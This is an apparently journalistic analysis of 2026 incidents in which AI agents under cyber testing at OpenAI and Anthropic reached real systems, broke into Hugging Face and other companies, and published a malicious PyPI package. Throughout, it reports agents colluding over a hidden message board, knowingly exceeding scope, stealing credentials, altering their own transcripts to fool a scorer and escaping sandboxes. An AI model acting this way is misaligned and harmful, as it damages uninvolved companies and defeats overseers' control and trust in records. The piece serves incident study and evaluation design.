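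OpenAI read the announcement as a customer. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role through a separate attack, this time by agents on its research systems. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Most of the serious damage to OpenAI's systems that day happened during those hours, although a response within an afternoon would be quick by the standards of many security teams. Some of that day's agents came from a third model, which had found key material that earlier agents had left in the package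 store.

On July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two of them because its intruder had used them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. Willison's favorite detail in the timeline is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by making this request.

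OpenAI also uses automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. These might have caught the agents sooner, but they were not running on the cyber tests. OpenAI says the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the comparison after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also might not have prevented the breach, since the one on June 27 had led to a decision to carry on.

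Shutting everything down took longer than stopping the runs. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI cut off its sandboxes' access to the store and later removed the store from the sandboxes. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and locked away its weights. On July 29, they found and shut down one more version.

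### What OpenAI said in July and in August

OpenAI published its first account on July 21, the day after it made the connection, and labeled the findings preliminary. It said that models under test had exploited an unknown flaw in the package store, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. The outline of this account has held up well, except for the motive, which is still open to question.

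The post did not mention the message board, the warnings in May and June, or the outage. OpenAI may not yet have connected the earlier events to the break-in. It is harder to believe that nobody there knew about the board, because responders had disabled the repositories behind it the day before. OpenAI was also likely to mislead readers when it wrote, directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had discovered only the attack on OpenAI, and it needed Hugging Face's help to identify the rest.

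On July 27, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the timeline that Schneier quotes, and OpenAI updated its own post the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the update with Hugging Face's account, which ran to 23 printed pages. In the update, OpenAI added that the model it had first called "pre-release" was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI described the message board in its talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August.

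Because of the gap between these accounts, even specialists misunderstood the incident. Ajeya Cotra of METR began an outside investigation a week before that talk. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says her picture of the incident at the time was "fundamentally incorrect". From the first post, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started several others. In fact, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had worked together.

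Most of the chronology above comes from the technical report of August 26. In it, OpenAI attributes the behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the models persisted over long runs, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned tasks.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had said that a fraction of the tasks might have no solution, but some of the 198 may only have been too hard for the models so far.

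As evidence for the second element, persistence, OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to join the board the more they reasoned. But this is hard to separate from the first element. Agents could stop once they solved their task, but those with unsolvable tasks rarely gave up and usually kept going until they ran out of budget. Their runs would therefore be the longest even if run length had no effect on whether agents joined the board. OpenAI's figures show that the agents that went out of bounds were stuck and had a lot of time, but not how much each condition contributed.

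Messages affected how far the attack went, because agents reused credentials and methods that others had posted. OpenAI describes one agent that held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and declined to take part.

The claim that the combination was rare is less convincing. By mid-May, an impossible task, an agent that would not give up and notes left for other agents had all appeared in training. After OpenAI wiped the board in July, agents rebuilt it within days. OpenAI itself reports that agents probed the surrounding systems more often as one training run went on. The damage was unusually large, but the behavior that led to it had been going on for two months.

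The three-part explanation also leaves out OpenAI's own decisions. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, whereas Horatau considered it mainly an operational failure. OpenAI acknowledges some of the operational problems in its summary, where it lists the missing monitors and the slow escalation as contributing factors. Readers who saw only the three-part explanation could miss that people had two chances to stop the agents before the outage.

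### How far a developer's own report can be trusted

The dates and the damage at Hugging Face are the best-supported parts of OpenAI's report because Hugging Face had its own records of them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from its platform's logs and from logs it had retrieved from the hijacked application on Modal. The actions were dated from July 9 to July 13, which matches OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. The two accounts are not completely independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's review, but each company could have noticed a serious error by the other.

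Only OpenAI can describe its sandbox settings and its staff's decisions. Many of its statements about them are embarrassing, such as the advice to let the run continue and the admission that monitors were not running, and a company has little reason to invent facts like that. Its reassuring statements, such as the claim that the incident did not affect its customers' data, need more caution. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it to assist the company's lawyers. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. In the week of the report, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed it about the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

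OpenAI's August report is not a complete account of what its agents had done. In September, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, reported that the agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Days later, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) cited researchers who had reviewed other activity from that month and said the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and searched the site itself for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's report covers the use of exposed tokens in May, but not the attack on RubyGems or the search for vulnerabilities. The report was about the July incident, so leaving these out may not have been an attempt to conceal them.

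That makes it a weak basis for judging how often such incidents happen. In its July 28 update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else of comparable severity, but had found "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. As with METR's catalogue, this count depends on how thorough the search was. OpenAI says it reviewed millions of runs, but the rising trends it published come from a training run that contributed to the research model. It chose that run because the resulting model had already misbehaved. The published figures don't show whether the trends are typical of OpenAI's training or peculiar to that model.

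The report also offers only a limited explanation of why the models were disposed to act this way. OpenAI gives a plausible account in which models were sometimes rewarded during training for probing their surroundings and so did it more, but it says only that this "may have contributed". Testing the idea would require a comparison, such as training a similar model without those rewards or rerunning the same situation with one condition changed. The published trends also concern the research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

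Even the agents' immediate aim is uncertain. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said the same in July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the earlier events in training or the company's handling of the incident, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is still the only source for what its staff knew in late May and why they let the run continue on June 27.

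## What outside investigators found

On August 26, the day OpenAI released its technical report, three outside researchers published a separate account of what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers. OpenAI had let them read the agents' messages and transcripts at its offices. Their report is the only detailed outside account of how the agents reasoned, and it changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

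### Six days on site

The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, largely because of gaps in the data. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In early August the team took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

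For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that a simple text search had linked to the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. Many were millions of tokens long. The team also had the board's contents, more than 70,000 messages and files. The team took a new sample of 100 messages and matched 99 to agents in the collection. This is better evidence that the collection was complete than its size, since a developer could supply a thousand transcripts and still leave out the important ones.

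### What the agents did together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 communicated through the main board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the experimental research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Only a small minority of the agents used the board. Many of the others may never have come across it, so their absence is little evidence of how they would have behaved. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly.

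Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on the board. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments there. The recipients often passed on some of their work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also set up mailboxes, named owners for shared tools, and developed a custom of asking for vetoes before risky steps.

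These arrangements worked unevenly. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, allowed the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others confidently predicted when their containers would next restart and were wrong.

The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers for joint experiments that could crash a volunteer's run or make its task impossible to pass. The recruiters mostly approached agents with little budget left, whose runs were nearly over. One agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed after others pressed it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and called the sacrifice "rational."

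Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. They add that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and that by July 13 the agents had still not found a general way to get impossible tasks past the scorer. Even so, designers who assume capabilities based on what one agent can do may underestimate what several can do together.

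The attack slowed partly because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. They included all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The team thinks an outside process ended their runs, but nobody has explained the shutdown. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer, so activity may have been declining anyway. The sudden drop is not good evidence that the agents decided to stop.

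### Why they attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI said that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. One problem with this explanation is that the agents could already get the answers themselves. Wijk and colleagues report that within four hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the correct flag for any ExploitGym task.

The agents did not think obtaining the flag would be enough to pass. Their instructions required them to exploit one specific flaw in the target software, and any other approach would count as failure. Many could not comply because their tasks were impossible. The agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had seen the flag by a forbidden route called themselves "poisoned" because they assumed the scorer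 would disqualify them.

The agents therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could make a pass look legitimate. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face, for example in records of other ExploitGym runs. Some thought part of the scorer might be running there. Some also thought Hugging Face might be hosting the practice targets, though the team could not establish why they thought so.

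The agents broke into another company to learn about a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The agents' mistake about the scorer was reasonable, given what the instructions said.

The agents' written reasoning broadly supports this account of the motive. The team had a model label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have more than one reason.

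| Reason the agent expressed | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

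When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled about 60% of agents as motivated by interest in the scorer and about 30% by interest in solutions or other agents' records. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap, because an agent might want another run's record either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's first explanation had some basis but was incomplete.

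The revision matters for test design. If the agents had only wanted solutions, testers could remove much of the temptation by keeping answer keys off the internet. It is harder to anticipate where an agent will look for clues about how a test will judge it. The warning that cheating would mean failure also seems to have backfired, because it led agents with impossible tasks to investigate how they would be judged. If they had known that nobody would check for cheating, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. That would have ruined the scores but might have spared Hugging Face.

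### The agents knew it was out of scope

Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what the task allowed, and the team found none that had concluded it was an intended part of the test. The case therefore differs from one in which a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings come from scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, which are good evidence that agents recognized the limit but a poor basis for estimating how many did.

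That recognition seldom changed what they did. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and held back on ethical grounds, but it kept using the company's stolen credentials. In another case, an agent found that it could send email from a hijacked application and asked the board whether to ask a real researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had supplied the board with working Hugging Face credentials.

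No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one, and some raised the matter on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority. Testers could easily give agents an obvious way to report a problem, though there is no evidence in these transcripts that many would have used it.

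The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain. They commonly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the team did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the board without contributing. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The team's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to investigate whether this training caused the behavior.

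### Whether the benchmark contributed

The last of the team's seven questions, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior. Wijk and colleagues answer that it had. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the specified way, and an agent stuck on one of them searches widely for a way to cheat. Because the tasks concern flaws in existing software, the agent often thinks of downloading other versions of the program or looking for published instructions. That search leads it to the package store, and in July it led agents to the message board. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that lasted for days, so they had the numbers and time to take on large joint projects. The agents then got the idea from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts.

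The sequence is plausible, but the team reconstructed it from records. The team did not run the same agents on a version of ExploitGym without impossible tasks, or on a different test under the same conditions. Some of the causes it lists, such as how many agents ran and for how long, were OpenAI's decisions rather than features of the benchmark. OpenAI also had an interest in finding fault with the benchmark rather than with its model.

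Agents also did not need ExploitGym to start working together. They had already built a message board in May, while training on ordinary tasks, and several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had tended to create unauthorized boards since at least then. The benchmark probably did make an attack more likely, and it gave agents a reason to be interested in Hugging Face.

### What altered transcripts mean for the evidence

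In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered part of the record of their own actions, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. Every investigation of this kind depends on transcripts, which investigators generally assume are accurate. METR's May catalogue contained no agent that had effectively erased its logs, and the team saw none do so in July. Still, investigators now also have to ask whether the agent could have changed the record.

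The alterations the team found were obvious, and none appears to have affected its account of the attack. The team also found no sign that agents had manipulated their written reasoning to deceive the scorer. The report acknowledges that a fully successful alteration might leave no trace. The team argues against this possibility because it would expect to have found some attempts of intermediate quality, between the crude tests it saw and a perfect forgery, and it found none.

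That is fairly reassuring, but a second record outside the agents' reach would be better. Hugging Face's logs provide one for much of the attack, but not for what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems.

The alterations also show the value of the extra visits. An early search for deception had missed the alterations, and the team found them only in mid-August. If the team had left after the two days originally planned, it would have treated all the transcripts as accurate in its report.

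### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, but nearly everything the team read came from July 7 or later. The team did see one transcript from the start of the period, produced by the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to take control of the package store. In that transcript, the agent finds a message board that others are already using. The cooperation had therefore begun before the events the team could examine, and the team could not explain how it arose. For the days between that transcript and early July, the team relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was not missing any critical steps.

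The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and what role the benchmark played. METR had earlier proposed a fuller list of topics for investigations like this one. The seven questions left out three topics on that list, all of which matter for predicting the next incident: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

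OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so many of the report's "quotations" are paraphrases. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. According to the team, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, beyond what the report points out.

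The team could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. So the team could study what the agents had done, but could not change one condition and see whether they would do it again.

Perhaps the oddest limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, also did most of the analysis. Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so the team delegated most of the work to agents running Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and in another case it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

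Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. One agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first write-up might have made the behavior sound too concerning. The team did not catch Sol lying but says it cannot rule that out.

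These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents on the board is fairly reliable because it comes from a text search. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgment about what counted as taking part. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the least reliable, because a sympathetic reader would be likely to overlook evidence of deception. The team warns that Sol may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

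### The dispute over independence

Critics objected to calling the report independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed on the questions, kept the right to redact, and given feedback that led to changes in emphasis and tone. Some compared this unfavorably with accident investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an invitation from the company it is investigating. They also said that, even without redaction, METR and Redwood had a reason to be gentle about this incident because they depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next one. One critic argued that the team should have withdrawn publicly once it found that the cooperation had begun before the period it was allowed to study.

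The team concedes part of this in a footnote. It writes that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by the report's substantive claims. The team took no payment apart from the credits. It praises OpenAI for answering questions and providing more data when asked.

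OpenAI largely controlled the agenda, as critics say, but their case against the findings is weaker. The report contradicts OpenAI's July explanation of the motive and describes at length how the company's models knowingly ignored their limits. When the team objected that it had only a minority of the relevant transcripts, OpenAI eventually supplied more than four times as many. The report is frank about one week in July, but it cannot answer questions about May or about the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

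In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed that OpenAI's own report mostly confirmed what was already known and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside report so startling that it would have seemed too neat as fiction.

### METR's later work with Anthropic

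METR has since agreed to a similar investigation at Anthropic, on broader terms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, announced that METR would examine four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during tests. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it, so one of the main restrictions on the OpenAI investigation would not apply. Its initial term was eight weeks, and both sides could agree to extend it. As of December 5, 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

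METR does not appear to have published a review of the UK incident either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on October 23 alongside a report on UK AISI's website. Anthropic describes that report as independent. UK AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it designed and ran the test, so it is assessing itself on what was wrong with the test, as OpenAI was in August.

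METR's reviews of Anthropic, published in October and November, concern the company's risk reporting and the pace of its research, but they show how much the terms of access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

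METR had extensive non-public data for two pieces published on November 5. Anthropic could again make redactions, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but disagreed about an early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

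The review with the least access had no redactions, while redactions removed much of the best evidence from the one in which METR saw far more. An outside report may have no redactions only because the investigators saw little that the company wanted to hide. Readers of METR's eventual report on the Claude incidents should first check what METR was able to see.

In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR under the agreement when it found a set of tests with internet access that its own search had missed. One of those tests contained the fourth incident.

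## Anthropic's search of its own test records

Anthropic's first search of its test records, in July, should have found the tests that surfaced in August. The company began that search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face break-in, to find out whether Claude, its family of models, had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Anthropic saw enough on the first day to stop all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public on July 30.

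### Two searches

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access during a cyber evaluation. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had many transcripts to sort, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed the tests that surfaced in August. When Anthropic scanned those, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. In its July post, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

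The first search therefore failed in selecting which transcripts to review, and there is no sign that the January transcript was reviewed and misjudged. Anthropic's second search largely avoided the need to select by covering almost everything, about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, from training, and from agents that other agents had started. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

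That search was much better, but it could still have missed incidents. Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible but weak check, since a search that caught only half of all such cases would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. Claude is also not an ideal reviewer of Claude transcripts. Anthropic found that another of its monitors, also built on a Claude model, would probably have missed one of the four incidents because the transcript's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The phrase about severity also allows for milder cases, which Anthropic did not count.

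### The shared setup

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for several leading developers. Irregular had worked with Anthropic since at least February 2025, when it took part in the security evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic uses outside firms partly because they offer more varied test environments than it could build alone.

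The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection until the July review. Neither has explained what the misunderstanding was, or which of them had expected the connection to be closed.

The prompts also set no scope. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026), the instructions in one of the tests included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. The two accounts are compatible, because an address gives an agent a starting point without forbidding it to go anywhere else. The sentence about the internet also described the environment without forbidding anything, so the model had no rule to follow once that description turned out to be false.

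Telling Claude falsely that it had no internet access may have been worse than not mentioning access at all, because a model that believes it is offline has some reason to conclude that any website it reaches is part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have acted differently when it came across real systems if the prompt had said the connection existed.

In each run, one agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to real systems after failing to reach its target or find the flag there.

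### What each model attacked

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the task impossible. It recognized this and issued a command to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it searched for the flag elsewhere and got into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

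Opus 4.6 had little evidence that these machines belonged to the test, and at one point its reasoning raised the possibility that they were someone else's. It continued until it ran out of budget. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to abort, although it has examined this case in less depth. The attempts count in the model's favor, and the broken command was Anthropic's fault, but Opus 4.6 could have left the machines alone even though it couldn't end its run.

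Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its roughly 2,070 actions on the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. The model made the same mistake in three other runs of the test.

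The model recognized that the website was real and wrote that it had found real users, but it assumed that the business was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site. It almost never considered whether anyone had given it permission. The fact that the target was real did not lead the model to stop in any of the four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied, it ended its attack only when the company's system stopped responding.

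This was the most serious damage Anthropic reported in July, when it said that Claude had taken credentials during the runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September account adds that Claude downloaded users' chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic's July post had disclosed that Claude copied the company's data, but not that it altered any.

Mythos 5's target was also a fictional company. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, expecting the company's machines to install it. Anthropic finds it plausible that the test's designers intended this solution but is not sure. If they did, the test needed an imitation registry in place of the real one the model used.

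The model found much evidence that the registry was real. When it ran into protections against automated sign-ups, it wrote that the page "smells like the REAL internet", and it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself otherwise. According to Anthropic, the model did not recognize the authorities vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, although the date was correct.

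Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to open an account, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Once the package was public, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The model thought the scanners were scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when the session timed out. The victims were mostly well-protected scanners only because of who happened to install the package, which the model did not control.

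The fourth model was an internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. It worked on its task as intended until Irregular's environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then spent around 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast, and a well-known public file store appeared to be missing. On balance the evidence favored a real internet, but the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

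After that, it scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and inferred that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the system remotely. (Anthropic first reported in September that the model had broken into several systems, then corrected this to one the next day.) Eventually it noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

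It was the only one of the four models to stop because a target was real, but only after taking more than 450 actions since it started breaking into its neighbors. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had behaved best, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's later replays of the run support that warning, since they suggest that the model was unlikely to stop where it did.

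### An open path and a broken barrier

OpenAI's agents got out in July by exploiting an unknown flaw in the package mirror. Anthropic stresses that its models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". This distinction is accurate but was easy for reporters to miss. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction explaining that, according to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped" their test environment.

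The open path was more obvious in some tests than in others. Opus 4.7's machine was connected directly to the internet. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model went through the target machines, which had their own connection. The early Opus 4.6 had used the same route in January. These models had to explore to find the way out, but the exercise required them to explore, and they had no working barrier to defeat.

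Evaluators learn more about a model's abilities when it breaks through a barrier than when the barrier is missing. OpenAI learned that its agents could find and use unpatched flaws, so its assumption about their abilities had been wrong. Anthropic learned nothing similar about its models' ability to escape, since a much weaker model could have used the open connection. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needed a barrier that would hold against a more capable agent, while Anthropic and Irregular needed to check that a barrier was in place.

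A broken barrier can also reveal more about what the model knew, because having to defeat a control shows an agent that it is going somewhere it shouldn't. If the agent instead finds an open connection after the testers said there was none, they have misled it. That makes it easier to believe that Mythos 5 or the research model was confused, but it is much weaker evidence of confusion in Opus 4.7, which knew that it was attacking a real business.

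A stuck agent tries whatever else it can reach, and the network settings determine how far that is. If the connection is open, the agent can reach a real company's systems almost by accident. If there is a barrier, a persistent agent with enough skill to break it can end up in the same place. OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that many of them could not pass, and Anthropic's had lost their targets or failed to find the flag. Both groups ended up in the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the test.

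Anthropic's models broke no barrier, but that is poor evidence of good behavior because these tests gave them none to break. Nobody can tell from the records whether the models would have respected one. The four incidents do show what the models did once they were outside, which is what mattered to the companies they attacked.

### Nobody had noticed

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations from the July incidents, and neither had detected the activity. It has since notified everyone affected, including the party in the January case, which it notified about seven months after the intrusion.

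Hugging Face, by contrast, caught its intruder within days, and this difference probably has more to do with the victims than with the models. Irregular says that most leading models found the website with the matching name easy to exploit because it lacked several common security practices. A company with weak defenses is an easy target for an agent and is also unlikely to notice the attack. Evaluators who wait for complaints will therefore tend to hear about attacks on well-defended companies and miss attacks on others.

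The testers had more opportunity to notice, since they held the transcripts. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity, and because the models usually strayed only after hundreds of steps. It also says that it normally has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. A single run could take up to 34 hours, which would have left little time to read transcripts.

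Outside experts criticized Irregular. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* (2026) that the company should have solved the problem before it offered testing services. Someone could have found the open connection before the test began by trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment, on both the agent's machines and the target machines. Irregular is right that telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one in thousands of long logs is hard, but this check doesn't require reading logs. Anthropic lists careful checking of every internet path as a measure that could have prevented the incidents.

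Irregular's post concentrates on the matching name. Its engineers had checked the fictional name against existing companies and websites, but they missed the real domain, which was little known. The company blames human oversight and also notes that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these two causes need different remedies and that Irregular does not say which one applied. His objection is fair, but the name matters less than he or Irregular suggests, because the match would have done no harm if the connection had been closed. Anthropic also reports no such match in the other three incidents.

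The post also says that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific model. This is reasonable for capabilities, because the website was easy to break into. The claim about behavior is less convincing. Irregular itself reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, and the website's weak security does not explain why a few of them left.

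Models from Irregular's other clients were involved in similar incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on July 27, and on July 29 Irregular notified OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target. In a post about tests run by outside firms, OpenAI (2026) says that its model had also been told it had no internet access, and that Irregular mentioned related incidents involving other developers. Meta confirmed one such incident in early August. Anthropic's transcripts also show that Opus 4.7 found an account on the business's system with an email address beginning "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left such accounts there.

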